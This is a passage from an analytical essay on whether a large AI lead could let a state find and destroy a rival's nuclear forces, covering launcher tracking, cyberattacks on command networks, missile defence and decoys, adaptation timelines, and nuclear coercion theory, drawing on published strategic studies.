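Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places and can shelter in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting. AI is more likely to help here than at sea. Winter-Levy points out that the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process, and that military parades provide pictures for training recognition software.

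Faster analysis helps because the area where a launcher might be grows quickly after each sighting. A launcher that can drive in any direction at speed v could be anywhere within an area of π(vt)² after time t. At 40 kilometres an hour, that is about 1,260 square kilometres after half an hour, but only about 13 after three minutes. Roads limit where a launcher can go, so the gain in practice would be smaller. Winter-Levy says that in most unclassified models, an attacker unsure of a launcher's position bombards the whole area with nuclear warheads. A smaller area therefore lets the same arsenal threaten more launchers.

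Recognition software cannot make up for gaps in collection. If no sensor covers a road for half an hour, the latest image may be half an hour old, however quickly the software analyzes it. To close the gap, the attacker needs more satellites or aircraft, which the rival can see and count.

Thomas MacDonald, who worked at the Carnegie Endowment before moving to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, has studied this contest between trackers and hiders. As Lalwani summarises his work, some of the hiders' best options are low-tech, such as hanging netting over roads or building decoys that look and act like launchers. If 100 launchers move among 400 convincing decoys, the attacker has to follow and perhaps strike 500 vehicles. In a crisis, the hider could also attack satellites and move its launchers through the gaps in coverage, although this would be very provocative. Driving faster helps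 too, because doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the area in which it could be.

None of these measures is perfect, so a state hiding its launchers has to keep adapting. Satellite radar can see through darkness and cloud, which once gave launchers much of their cover. A decoy that looks real in a photograph may not look real on radar or behave like a real launcher for weeks.

### The launcher hunts in Iraq and Iran

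Conventional wars are the closest thing to a test of these methods. In 1991, as the previous section described, the coalition claimed to have destroyed about 100 Iraqi launchers, but the official survey could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. Israel had far better sensors when it attacked Iran in June 2025. Four days into the war, its military said it had destroyed more than 120 launchers, about a third of Iran's total. Even if that is accurate, about two-thirds remained, and Iran was still firing missiles on the last morning of the war, eight days later.

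The Israeli figure, like the 1991 claims, is the attacker's own count, and claims from the 2026 campaign against Iran need the same caution. An independent assessment would have to distinguish destroyed launchers from damaged ones, decoys, and launchers that a crew could dig out from behind a collapsed tunnel entrance. Satellite pictures can confirm a wrecked truck in the open, but they show much less of what is in a tunnel. A fall in the number of missiles fired doesn't prove that launchers were destroyed, because crews may be hiding, saving missiles or waiting for orders.

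Even an accurate count would be weak evidence about Russia or China. Israel claimed control of the air over western Iran within days, so it could watch and strike the same places repeatedly. A disarming strike on Russia or China would have to hit launchers across a much larger and better-defended country within minutes or hours. Iranian crews also gave away their positions by firing, whereas a nuclear launcher can stay hidden until it is needed. A launcher that Israel missed could do only conventional damage, but a missed nuclear launcher could destroy one of the attacker's cities.

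A conventional war understates what a nuclear attacker could do in one respect, because a nuclear warhead can destroy a mobile launcher whose location is known only roughly, while a conventional bomb has to land close to it. The campaign against Iran suggests that hunting launchers has become much easier since 1991 for an attacker with control of the air and plenty of time, but a state attempting a disarming strike would probably have neither.

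### Command and control

Disabling the command network is attractive because the attacker might not have to find every weapon. If no order to fire got through, 300 intact missiles could remain unlaunched. Simultaneous failures, which can ruin a disarming strike, would here help the attacker.

The American nuclear command network contains more than 150 systems, including infrared satellites, ground radars, command posts and communications links. Winter-Levy thinks AI might make it easier to track mobile command posts, target airborne ones and attack early-warning satellites. He considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to make a difference. Malware might interfere with warning systems or delay orders, and even a short delay could give the rest of the attack time to arrive.

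AI would not help much against a deep bunker, because the attacker may already know where it is and still be unable to destroy it. Lalwani says that some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. Aircraft are another backup, and the curvature of the Earth limits how far away a surveillance radar can see them. Nuclear states also build redundant networks that use different software and frequencies, and some parts may not be digital. A single flaw is therefore unlikely to disable the whole system, and the defender can also use AI to look for flaws.

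A cyberattack is also very difficult to test. The attacker would probably need lasting access to its rival's networks, and if the rival discovered the intrusion, it might conclude that a first strike was coming. Testing the malware on the real network would carry the same risk. The attacker could build a replica, but only from what it knows about one of its rival's most secret systems. Malware that worked every time on the replica might still fail on the real network.

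Attackers could also target the information that reaches leaders. NTI (2025), a Nuclear Threat Initiative report drawing on interviews with 32 experts, raises the concern that keeping a human in the loop may not be enough if AI undermines the information that person relies on. An attacker might hope to manipulate that information to hide an attack until it was too late to respond. But manipulated or merely unreliable data could also convince leaders that they were under attack when they weren't.

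Some states have prepared for an attack that kills their leaders. A British submarine commander who concludes that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country opens a letter of last resort from the prime minister, which may contain an instruction to retaliate. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand", so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. Winter-Levy describes the system as automatic, but former Soviet officers have described a crew in a protected bunker who would make the final decision.

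These arrangements make it riskier for an attacker to rely on cutting communications. In the British case, silence from home could help persuade a commander to open the letter. Perimeter depends on its own sensors and radio links, which could be attacked, but the attacker would have to defeat it as well as the ordinary command system. An attacker that silenced the leaders but left the weapons intact might provoke the retaliation it was trying to prevent.

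### Missile defence

The last route is to shoot down whatever the rival manages to launch. For missiles fired between the United States and Russia or China, the defender has less than 30 minutes to detect the launch, track objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound, predict their paths and hit them. Lalwani thinks American defences would probably work against a single intercontinental missile but do much worse against a barrage.

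Decoys make it much harder to stop the warheads that survive a first strike. A long-range missile spends most of its flight in space, where a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead because there is no air to slow the balloon down. Suppose that 15 warheads survive and that each interceptor has an independent 60% chance of a hit. To have at least a 90% chance of stopping them all, the defender has to fire six interceptors at each warhead, or 90 in total. If each warhead comes with ten decoys that the defender cannot tell apart from it, the defender has to fire at all 165 objects, which takes 990 interceptors. The American ground-based system for stopping long-range missiles had 44 interceptors in 2025.

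AI that could distinguish the warheads perfectly would bring the requirement back down from 990 to 90. But it would have to learn from reliable data on the rival's decoys, which the rival has good reason to hide. As Winter-Levy points out, a state that expects others to watch its missile tests could even add misleading features to spoil the observers' training data.

AI might also predict trajectories better, speed up decisions and help engineers design lighter, more agile interceptors. Winter-Levy still expects the side firing the missiles to keep its advantage. The retaliating state can fire from unexpected directions, use missiles that manoeuvre, launch large salvos or attack the defences directly. For how the competition between missiles and defences is likely to develop, he recommends work by Laura Grego, a physicist who studies missile defence.

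Interceptors in orbit could avoid many decoys by hitting a missile during its first few minutes of powered flight. But satellites circle the Earth, so at any moment most interceptors would be too far from the launch site to reach the missile. A 2025 study by the American Physical Society estimated that countering a rapid salvo of ten North Korean solid-fuelled missiles would take about 16,000 interceptors in orbit. AI could save some seconds of decision time and perhaps make each interceptor cheaper, but most would still be out of position.

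Cost estimates for Golden Dome, the national missile shield that President Trump announced in 2025, vary widely, mainly because the name can refer to very different shields. Trump put the cost at $175 billion that May. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a constellation of space-based interceptors able to stop just one or two missiles could cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years. Winter-Levy gives a figure of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might block North Korea's arsenal but, he says, definitely could not block one the size of Russia's. Golden Dome is still in development, and building a full missile-defence system takes years, during which rivals can respond.

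A missile defence that couldn't stop a full Russian attack might still stop the few missiles left after a first strike, so Russia or China could reasonably worry about it even if it looked useless on its own. But missile defence can't stop weapons that don't arrive by missile, such as Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that Russia is developing. Poseidon can carry a nuclear warhead and, according to reports that Horowitz cites, has a range of 10,000 nautical miles.

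### AI and deception

On all three routes, the attacker relies on data that its rival can try to distort. Edward Geist argues that states could use AI to optimise this deception, offsetting the apparent gains in detection. A program could, for example, test thousands of decoy designs and patterns of movement against recognition software and keep the ones that fool it most often. Researchers already do something similar when they alter a picture slightly so that an image classifier misidentifies it.

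Useful deception does not always require advanced AI. Stefanick notes that a looped recording of a real submarine may be enough for an acoustic decoy. Shallow water makes the decoy more convincing because it strips out high-frequency details that would help a distant listener recognise the fake. Russia's Rubin design bureau advertises an underwater drone, Surrogat, that can imitate a submarine and has a range of about 1,400 kilometres, but outsiders cannot confirm how well it works.

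*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a 2026 RAND report by Zachary Burdette and colleagues, examines hiding versus finding in warfare more broadly, as one of its four competitions. Its overall conclusion favours mass and deception. This fits Geist's argument but does not independently support it, because Geist is a co-author of the report (which one library record lists under Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, 2026). Burdette and colleagues also call their assessment preliminary. Mass could help either side in a nuclear contest, because cheap machines can serve as decoys for the hider or as sensors for the finder.

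Geist goes further and argues that some of the detection problems may be computationally intractable, so even extremely advanced AI couldn't solve them. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far. Geist's claim is hard to assess without specifying the sensors. A problem that can't be solved with one sensor's readings can become easy with readings from a better one, and a state with a large lead in AI might be able to build that better sensor.

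The argument from deception is also weakest when one state has a large lead. The weaker state has to design its decoys without knowing exactly which sensors and software they must fool, and a decoy that works against one type of sensor may fail against another. The leader's AI might identify most of them. But the leader would have trouble confirming this, because it cannot count the decoys it has missed. Any remaining doubt benefits the weaker state, even if its decoys are worse than it hopes.

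Deception is therefore more likely to keep an attacker uncertain than to keep the weapons safe. That uncertainty may be enough to deter a cautious government. A reckless one might attack anyway, and if its software had correctly identified the decoys, its uncertainty would not protect the rival's weapons.

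## Judging whether the rival can adapt in time

A new way of finding or stopping nuclear weapons helps an attacker only until the other side works out how to defeat it. Winter-Levy's comparison of the leader's speed with the rival's can be set out as a timeline that starts on the day one state takes a clear lead in AI. The leader needs time A to turn its lead into working equipment. The rival notices after time N and needs a further time D to protect its weapons. If N + D is longer than A, the rival faces a window of vulnerability lasting N + D − A, when the leader has the new capability and the rival has not yet protected its weapons against it.

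Suppose the leader spends three years building satellites that can follow mobile launchers. The rival notices after one year and needs six months to hide its roads, so it finishes 18 months before the satellites are ready and is never vulnerable to them. If its only answer were a new class of submarine that took seven years to build, it would be vulnerable for five years. Secrecy can matter as much as speed. If the leader takes a year to write better software for reading images it already collects, and the rival finds out a year after the software is finished, a six-month response still leaves the rival vulnerable for 18 months.

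A disarming strike requires the attacker to hold several temporary advantages at the same time. If software exposes the rival's launchers in 2034 but the rival hides them again by 2035, an interceptor network that is ready in 2037 comes too late to help.

### The cost-exchange ratio

Pimpale thinks a large AI lead could open all the necessary windows at the same time, because he believes the main obstacle to a disarming strike has always been expense. His argument uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of an extra weapon with what the other side must spend to neutralise it. Suppose another nuclear missile costs the rival $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs the leader $10 million. Ten more missiles would cost the rival $10 million to build and the leader $100 million to stop, so the rival can restore its deterrent by building more. If AI cuts the interceptor's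 price to $100,000 while the rival, without comparable AI, still pays $1 million per missile, the leader can stop the same ten missiles for $1 million, and an arms race would exhaust the rival first.

This example requires the price to fall a hundredfold, but Pimpale forecasts roughly a tenfold fall for the mid-2030s. That would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, and both sides would pay the same. Equal prices might be enough for the United States against Russia, which has a much smaller economy, but they would make it hard to outspend China.

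The example also assumes that one interceptor stops one missile. In the earlier case of 15 surviving warheads, the defender had to fire six interceptors at each warhead to have a 90% chance of stopping them all. At $100,000 apiece, that is $600,000 per warhead, which is still less than the missile cost. If each warhead travels with ten decoys that the defender can't tell apart from it, the cost rises to $6.6 million per warhead and the ratio favours the rival again. A defender with cheap interceptors therefore also needs a way to recognise decoys or to hit missiles before they release them.

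Pimpale proposes both, and his plan for hitting missiles early relies on about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. He puts the cost at about $20 billion, or $200,000 per interceptor including launch. Because the interceptors are spread around the whole Earth, his working example needs 10,000 of them to cover each additional missile fired from the same place, which comes to $2 billion per missile. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives a lower figure of 1,600 interceptors for one North Korean missile, which would still cost $320 million at Pimpale's price. A real intercontinental missile costs far more than $1 million, but it would be cheap compared with either sum.

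Pimpale's interceptors would only face the missiles left after a first strike, which are much easier to stop when scattered than in a salvo. Interception works well against mobile launchers, which carry one missile each, but less well against a submarine the attacker has missed, because he estimates that it can fire about one missile a minute from the same spot.

### Where the savings would come from

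The forecast of a tenfold saving relies on aerospace companies spending much of their money on office work. Pimpale looked at the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development made up 28% to 48% of their spending, and administration and sales another 21% to 22%. The remaining 31% to 51% went on producing and launching the rockets. If AI did all the research and administration for free and production costs stayed the same, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, AI would also have to cut production costs, which include technicians' wages and materials, by two-thirds to four-fifths.

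Pimpale expects some of this to happen because component prices also include a lot of office work. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to measure which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its physical parts may cost only a few thousand. He expects larger savings in defence, where companies pay for extra documentation and staff with security clearances. Both points are reasonable, but a production run of 100,000 interceptors would make the design cost per interceptor very small anyway. Most of the remaining cost would be manufacturing, where AI without better robots helps least.

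Construction costs are even harder to cut. Pimpale thinks AI could lower the cost of a ground-based interceptor to about $3 million, but its silo costs about $21 million, mostly for labour and materials. He suggests grouping interceptors in batteries to share that cost. He acknowledges that mass production is his largest technical uncertainty, because much of the knowledge needed to run a production line is not written down where an AI could learn it.

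### Two to five years

Pimpale estimates that a state could break out, meaning build everything it needs, two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead in AI. He sets this between 2032 and 2038, assuming that AI keeps improving at about its recent pace. In his scenario, AI can by then do almost all routine office work and most programming, and the armed forces and their suppliers have adopted it as fully as they can, but it doesn't have to be superintelligent. He doesn't specify how large the lead must be.

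Even the low end of his range looks optimistic by his own figures. He says that missile defence makes the whole scheme viable and would take three to five years to build, so a two-year breakout would require much of it to exist already. The United States has started work on Golden Dome and plans to launch the first satellites of a new radar constellation in 2028, but starting early also gives the rival more warning.

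Launching is a bottleneck too. A hundred thousand interceptors weighing a tonne each would take 1,000 launches of a rocket that carries 100 tonnes, or nearly one a day for three years. Pimpale budgets for a launch price of $100 per kilogram, compared with about $1,600 today on SpaceX's Falcon 9. At today's price, launching the constellation would cost $160 billion instead of $10 billion.

Testing limits how much time AI can save, however good it gets. If design takes three years of a five-year project and AI makes the design work instantaneous, the project still takes two years. Pimpale likewise expects development to slow once the AI has to wait for people to run experiments. Armed forces then have to learn to use the equipment. As Winter-Levy says, they rarely adopt a technology as fast as engineers invent it, and this operation would involve thousands of steps with no room for error.

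### What the rival can do quickly

The rival's own forces can also be slow to change. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives two American examples: construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. The paper warns that if AI speeds up science appreciably, a state that changes its forces this slowly might be unable to stay ahead of new ways to defeat its deterrent.

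| Task | Side | Estimated time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netting over roads, decoy launchers | Rival | Weeks to months | Pimpale |
| New surveillance satellites | Leader | At least 1–2 years | Pimpale |
| Network for finding submarines | Leader | 2–4 years | Pimpale |
| Defence against a weakened retaliation | Leader | 3–5 years | Pimpale |
| New submarines, with AI doing most of the design | Either | 5–7 years at best | Pimpale |
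| Modest changes to a warhead, without advanced AI | Either | About 10 years | *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* |

A rival that needed new submarines or warheads would probably adapt too late. But it can respond much sooner by using its existing forces differently. It can keep more submarines at sea and have them patrol deeper and more slowly, which weakens the traces they leave at the surface. It can also route them past its own sensors and warships, which might detect a drone following behind. On land, it can move launchers out of their garrisons within days.

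The two sides might keep countering each other's measures in the contest over mobile launchers. Pimpale expects the rival to hide its launchers from radar satellites by covering stretches of road with metal mesh, and from optical satellites by adding opaque fabric. The leader could then look for exhaust fumes leaking through the covers. The rival would have to seal and ventilate these tunnels or run the launchers on electricity, both of which are expensive. Pimpale compares the result to basing schemes for the MX missile that the United States considered and abandoned in the 1980s. The rival would have turned a cheap mobile force into a costly one tied to fixed tunnels, but he accepts that many of the launchers would plausibly survive.

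He thinks the leader would still win because its AI lets it finish each round faster. This is convincing when a round requires only new software. But new satellites would take the leader at least a year or two, however quickly it designs them, while the rival can hang fabric in months. The leader's advantage grows in later rounds, when the rival also has to build something complicated.

### More warheads and other ways to deliver them

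Building more weapons is the most familiar response. It doesn't require advanced AI, and Pimpale agrees that it would work in the short term. It works poorly over a longer period against an attacker that keeps improving, because each tenfold fall in the attacker's failure rate requires a tenfold larger arsenal to keep the same number of survivors. Against a strike with a 99% chance of destroying each weapon, a force of 300 leaves 3 survivors on average. If the chance rises to 99.9%, the rival needs 3,000 weapons to leave the same 3. Dispersal is much more efficient, since in the earlier example it added about 19 survivors without any new weapons.

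A rival that expects its missiles to fail could turn to other delivery systems, such as Russia's Poseidon underwater drone. Pimpale doesn't consider Poseidon a major threat because it can only strike coasts, where a defender could place sonar and wait with ordinary torpedoes. He may be too dismissive, since Russia claims a speed of up to 100 knots, much faster than most torpedoes, and a defender would have to be in the right place before the drone arrived. But a drone that fast would be noisy, and outsiders have verified little of what Russia says about it.

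States could also smuggle nuclear devices into an enemy's territory in advance. Winter-Levy compares this to Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields with weapons it had smuggled deep into Russia. A hidden device wouldn't have to get past interceptors, but the government that planted it would risk losing control of it, and its discovery could start the war it was supposed to prevent.

The most extreme proposal is a "salted" bomb, designed to produce as much long-lived fallout as possible, which a state would detonate on its own soil. Pimpale thinks the threat could deter even a much more advanced opponent. But most of the fallout would land near the explosion, so the state would mainly be threatening to poison its own people. The state would also have to announce the bomb to deter anyone, and the leading state could then target it.

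### Programmes the rival can see

How early the rival starts adapting depends on what it notices. Missile defence is especially hard to hide because large fields of interceptors and huge satellite constellations have few other plausible purposes. Governments also react to much smaller deployments. When the United States placed a THAAD missile-defence battery in South Korea to defend against North Korea, China protested strongly because the battery might help to distinguish Chinese warheads from decoys.

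Surveillance is easier to conceal, since a radar satellite has many civilian uses. Better analysis may leave no visible sign. Pimpale therefore sees a strong case for secretly developing the means to find launchers, before the rival has put up its netting.

If the leader works only in secret, it has more time before the rival adapts, but it must do without most of the missile defence that would make an imperfect strike tolerable. Building that defence would give the rival three to five years of warning, which is more than enough for netting, decoys and a larger arsenal. The leader could build the defence openly and keep its surveillance secret, but a rival that sees interceptors being built is likely to hide its missiles more carefully.

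The rival also doesn't need proof of a breakthrough to prepare for one. It knows roughly when foreign satellites pass overhead, and it can assume that software will process their images faster each year. Netting is cheap enough to put up as a precaution. Some governments would still wait too long. Winter-Levy cites work by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, who found that the Soviet Union was somewhat slow to respond to American submarine tracking during parts of the Cold War.

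### The present gap between the United States and China

Pimpale's argument depends on the rival lacking comparable AI, but China currently has it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Late-2026 estimates are similar. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months, and Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap may grow to as much as nine.

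Stanford's AI Index, by contrast, calls the US-China gap "effectively closed", with the best American model ahead by 2.7% in March 2026, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). The two findings are compatible, because a small difference in scores can still take months to make up. The lag in months is the more useful measure here, because the question is whether the rival can adapt in time.

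If China stays seven months behind, then seven months into an American breakout it would have AI as good as the United States had at the start. It would then have 17 months to use that AI before a two-year programme ended, or 53 months before a five-year one did. A 14-month gap would still leave 10 or 46 months. American AI would have improved in the meantime, but China would not need the best AI to design better decoys. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly suggests that states threatened by new technologies may be able to use the same technologies to restore the balance, though it says how they would do so is not yet fully apparent.

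The gap in months could understate the American advantage. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power, so it could run far more copies of an equally good model on military engineering. Chinese companies also benefit from following closely behind, because they can copy proven techniques and train their models on the outputs of American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that without this help China would be 13 to 14 months behind. A government that treated its AI as a military secret might cut off much of that help, and outsiders would be unable to measure the secret model's capabilities.

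Nobody has established how large a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States needed to be before it could comfortably slow down, and none had a clear answer. For a disarming strike, the lead would have to last longer than it takes to build the hardware, and a seven-month lead is much too short for that unless it grows.

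### If AI progress becomes much faster

The gap in AI ability between the leader and its rival could grow quickly if AI began to do most of the work of improving AI. A rival that stayed the same number of months behind would then be further behind in ability. If the leader made ten years of progress at today's pace in one year, a rival seven months behind would be almost six years behind at today's pace.

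An AI takeoff could improve analysis and produce new cyberattacks almost at once, but satellites and interceptors would still have to be built and launched. A takeoff that affected only software might therefore expose mobile launchers for a few months, until the rival covered its roads, while the leader still had no missile defence. For the larger claim to hold, AI would have to speed up construction too, perhaps through highly automated factories. If the leader could build its interceptors in six months instead of three to five years, the rival would get very little warning, even from a programme it could openly observe.

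*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers what would have happened if the United States had acquired a fully developed intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. Washington would have been sorely tempted to strike before Moscow could diversify its forces. In reality, these weapons arrived gradually enough for each side to respond.

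Institutions would slow both sides. The leader would have to test its new systems and persuade its own commanders to trust them, and the faster the systems arrived, the less evidence anyone would have that they worked. The rival would first have to realise what was happening. Its best protection would be measures it had already taken or could take within days, such as sending more launchers and submarines out on patrol.

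### China, Russia and the smaller nuclear states

China would be the rival most likely to adapt in time. Its arsenal is much smaller than Russia's, and its submarines are easier to find than America's, but it has its own AI companies and an enormous industrial base. It could use any delay gained through decoys or dispersal to build more durable protection. If China led instead, its factories might help it with the production problems in Pimpale's scenario. The United States would depend heavily on submarines spread across the open ocean because it has no mobile intercontinental missiles, and it could not replace those submarines quickly.

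Russia has a very large and varied arsenal but almost no AI industry. Pimpale assumes that by the 2030s it would rely on open models, which anyone can download and run, and that these would be several years behind the best models. The gap is much smaller now, with Epoch AI finding that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Russia would still need enough chips to run them, and companies might stop releasing their strongest models once governments saw them as military assets. But Russia already has thousands of warheads, and many of its cheapest countermeasures need little AI. It is more vulnerable in the long run, because it would have to keep replacing submarines and launchers for decades while its share of the world economy shrank.

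The smaller nuclear states have the least room to adapt. Britain normally keeps one missile submarine on patrol. An attacker with a 95% chance of finding any given submarine would have the same chance of finding that one, compared with a 74% chance of finding all six in the earlier example. North Korea has few weapons, and because it depends on China for much of its food and fuel, it would struggle to pay for several rounds of countermeasures.

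Some of these states have protection beyond their own weapons. An attacker that struck Britain would also have to consider the American and French arsenals, because NATO members have promised to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. North Korea has defence treaties with two nuclear-armed states, China and Russia. Its missiles also don't have to cross the Pacific to do unacceptable damage. Even if the United States could intercept every missile aimed at its own cities, it would still have to protect Seoul and Tokyo, which North Korean missiles could reach in minutes.

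## Judging whether the capability makes a threat succeed

Suppose a state with a large lead in AI can destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons, and the rival has not adapted in time. To turn that capability into concessions, the leading state still has to make a demand, convince the rival that refusing would be worse than complying, and accept some risk of nuclear war in the meantime. The capability helps least with the largest demands.

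### Brinkmanship

Nuclear threats between states that can both retaliate are weak because carrying one out would be suicidal. Thomas Schelling's solution was brinkmanship, in which a state keeps taking steps that could lead to war by accident or loss of control until the other side gives in. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) retell his example of two mountain climbers tied together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because both would die. But one can move closer to the edge, where a slip is more likely, and the other may give in to end the danger. The political scientist Robert Powell modeled this contest of resolve, which Jervis also studied, with formal game theory.

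In the simplest version, each state weighs its stake in the dispute against the harm it would suffer in a war. Let S be how much better off it would be winning peacefully than giving in, and C how much worse off it would be in a war than after a peaceful win. If holding out leads to war with probability r and to a peaceful win otherwise, holding out is better than giving in as long as r × C is less than S. The highest risk of war the state will accept is therefore S/C.

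Suppose the leading state has a stake of 20 and a war would cost it 1,000. It will accept up to a 2% risk of war. Its rival has a stake of 50 and the same cost of war, so it will accept up to 5%. As the risk rises, the leading state gives up first. Now suppose that counterforce cuts the leading state's cost of war to 100, because few of the rival's weapons would survive to hit it. It will then accept up to a 20% risk, and the rival gives up first. A less effective strike would also work, since any cost below 400 would let the leading state outlast the rival.

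The result changes again if the demand threatens the survival of the rival's regime. If the rival's stake rises to 1,000, giving in is as bad for it as war, so it will accept any risk of war. The leading state could match that only if its own loss from war fell to 20, at which point it would be willing to fight a war over the issue. Counterforce can therefore decide a dispute over a moderately important issue but does little for a state that wants to dictate terms.

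The capability is more dangerous than these examples suggest because governments rarely know each other's stakes. If the leading state can't tell whether the rival's stake is 50 or 1,000, it has to push the risk past 5% to find out. A government that accepts only a 2% risk wouldn't go that far, but one that accepts 20% might.

### Superiority and resolve

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, starts from the same theory of brinkmanship and argues that nuclear superiority helps states win crises. On this view, a state that would suffer less in a war can take more risk. Superiority therefore works partly by increasing resolve, so the two are not rival explanations of who wins.

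Charles Glaser, who opens the H-Diplo roundtable on Kroenig's later book, replies that Kroenig's argument doesn't overcome the long-standing case that superiority adds little when both sides can destroy each other. Kroenig measures damage partly by the number of cities destroyed and people killed, and he thinks a state gains leverage if it can kill more of its rival's people than the rival can kill in return.

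Much of the disagreement is about whether C, the harm from a war, keeps rising with every city lost. Suppose a state expects 100 warheads to hit it, and new weapons halve that to 50. If C is proportional to the number of hits, it falls from 1,000 to 500, and the state will accept a 4% risk of war instead of 2%. But if 50 warheads are enough to destroy the country as a functioning society, C might fall only to 990, and the state would accept barely more than 2%. On most views, cutting the number of hits to one or two would make a large difference to C, so the disagreement matters most for a state whose lead is large but incomplete.

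Both sides can claim some support from past crises. *Survivability Not Superiority*, by Higgins and colleagues, calls Kroenig's statistical result extremely fragile, while *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) suggests that studies disagree because different crises follow different logics. Kroenig's mechanism seems sound when the rival has only a moderate stake in the dispute. It is much less convincing for demands that threaten the rival's regime, because reducing the harm one side would suffer in a war does not reduce what the other would lose by surrendering.

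### When carrying out the threat would pay

In brinkmanship, the danger is a war that neither side starts on purpose. The strongest claims about AI and counterforce involve a more direct threat, in which the leading state says it will disarm its rival unless the rival complies. The rival has to judge whether the leading state would carry out the threat.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a simple formula for this, as a side comparison in a paper on the race to build artificial general intelligence. A first strike is worthwhile only if success would be worth at least

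V* = (I + (1 − p)D)/p

Here p is the chance that the strike neutralises the rival's arsenal before it can retaliate (Tan writes it as π). D is the damage from nuclear war, which the attacker suffers if the strike fails. I is the sunk cost of the investment in Tan's main model, and for a nuclear strike it can stand for any losses the attacker suffers even if the strike succeeds. The formula comes from setting the expected gain, pV, equal to the expected losses, (1 − p)D + I, assuming that waiting is worth about zero.

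| Chance that the strike disarms the rival | Lowest value worth striking for, if I = 10 | Lowest value worth striking for, if I = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19,200 | 21,000 |
| 50% | 1,020 | 1,200 |
| 90% | 122 | 222 |
| 99% | 20 | 111 |
| 99.9% | 11 | 101 |

With D at 1,000, a strike with a 50% chance of success would make sense only for a prize worth more than avoiding the war, so the rival would have good reason to treat the threat as a bluff. At 99%, a prize of about 20 is enough, and the threat becomes believable even over fairly minor issues. This steep fall in the prize needed to justify a strike is the best argument that counterforce could produce coercive power.

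But p has to cover the whole operation, not each weapon. In the earlier example of a rival with 300 weapons, a 99% chance of destroying each one gave only about a 5% chance of destroying them all. That falls in the first row of the table, where almost nothing would justify a strike. Reaching the 90% row required a 99.965% chance of destroying each one.

The formula also treats every failure as equally bad, although a failed strike might leave the rival with three weapons or with most of its arsenal. A damage-limiting attacker would use a lower D if only three weapons survived. The formula also sets the value of waiting at zero, which is right only in a stable standoff. If the leading state expects its advantage to disappear, or fears that the rival will attack first, it may prefer to strike even when the formula favours waiting. The rest of Tan's paper assumes that the first country to build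 artificial general intelligence would face no credible second strike, which sceptics of AI-enabled counterforce dispute.

### Revealing the capability without losing it

A rival can't give in to a capability it doesn't know about. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, compare the problem to the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy the world if anyone attacks the country, but doesn't tell anyone in time. That machine would have worked just as well if everyone had known about it, but many real military advantages become less effective once revealed. A method of finding submarines, unlike a tank, may stop working once the enemy understands it.

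The United States tracked Soviet missile submarines very successfully in the 1960s and kept this secret, for fear that the Soviet navy would make its boats quieter. A spy ring then gave the secret away, and the United States needed years to recover even part of its ability to track them. Green and Long also describe CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme of the early 1980s meant to interfere with Soviet command and control, including the control of nuclear forces. According to East German intelligence sources, the programme existed, but Washington never hinted at it to Moscow, apparently because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily.

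A government could announce without proof that it can find all its rival's weapons, but the rival would probably think it was lying. In *Conceal or Reveal*, a later article on the same problem, Green and Long conclude that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when they could replace it and when they doubt that the adversary can respond.

AI software that finds mobile launchers is poorly suited to making threats if no other method works as well, because a rival that learns about it can respond with cheap netting and decoys. Interceptors are better suited because they still work after the rival has seen them. The leading state may therefore have the most trouble making threats with the capabilities it can develop fastest, such as this software.

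A state can partly avoid this problem by showing what a weapon can do while withholding the technical details. Green and Long recount that in the 1980s the United States appears to have let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft were a real threat while feeding Soviet spies false information about how they worked. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft. Holmes (2020) recommends this approach in *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's later article.

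This would be harder with a disarming strike, because the leading state would have to prove that it has missed nothing. Suppose it sends its rival photographs of ten of the rival's 100 hidden launchers. The rival learns that those ten were exposed, but a state that had found only ten could have sent the same photographs. Photographs of all 100 would be much more convincing, at least for the few hours before the launchers moved. The rival would also study what the exposed launchers had in common and change how it hides them.

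### Trusting a system that nobody has tested

The leading state's own government has to believe in the capability too. Winter-Levy points out that a disarming strike could mean launching hundreds or even thousands of nuclear weapons based on a prediction that they will destroy all of the rival's. He also thinks leaders would find the danger of a failed strike much more vivid than the danger of losing an AI race, because they know what nuclear war looks like, but nobody knows how bad it would be if another state won the race.

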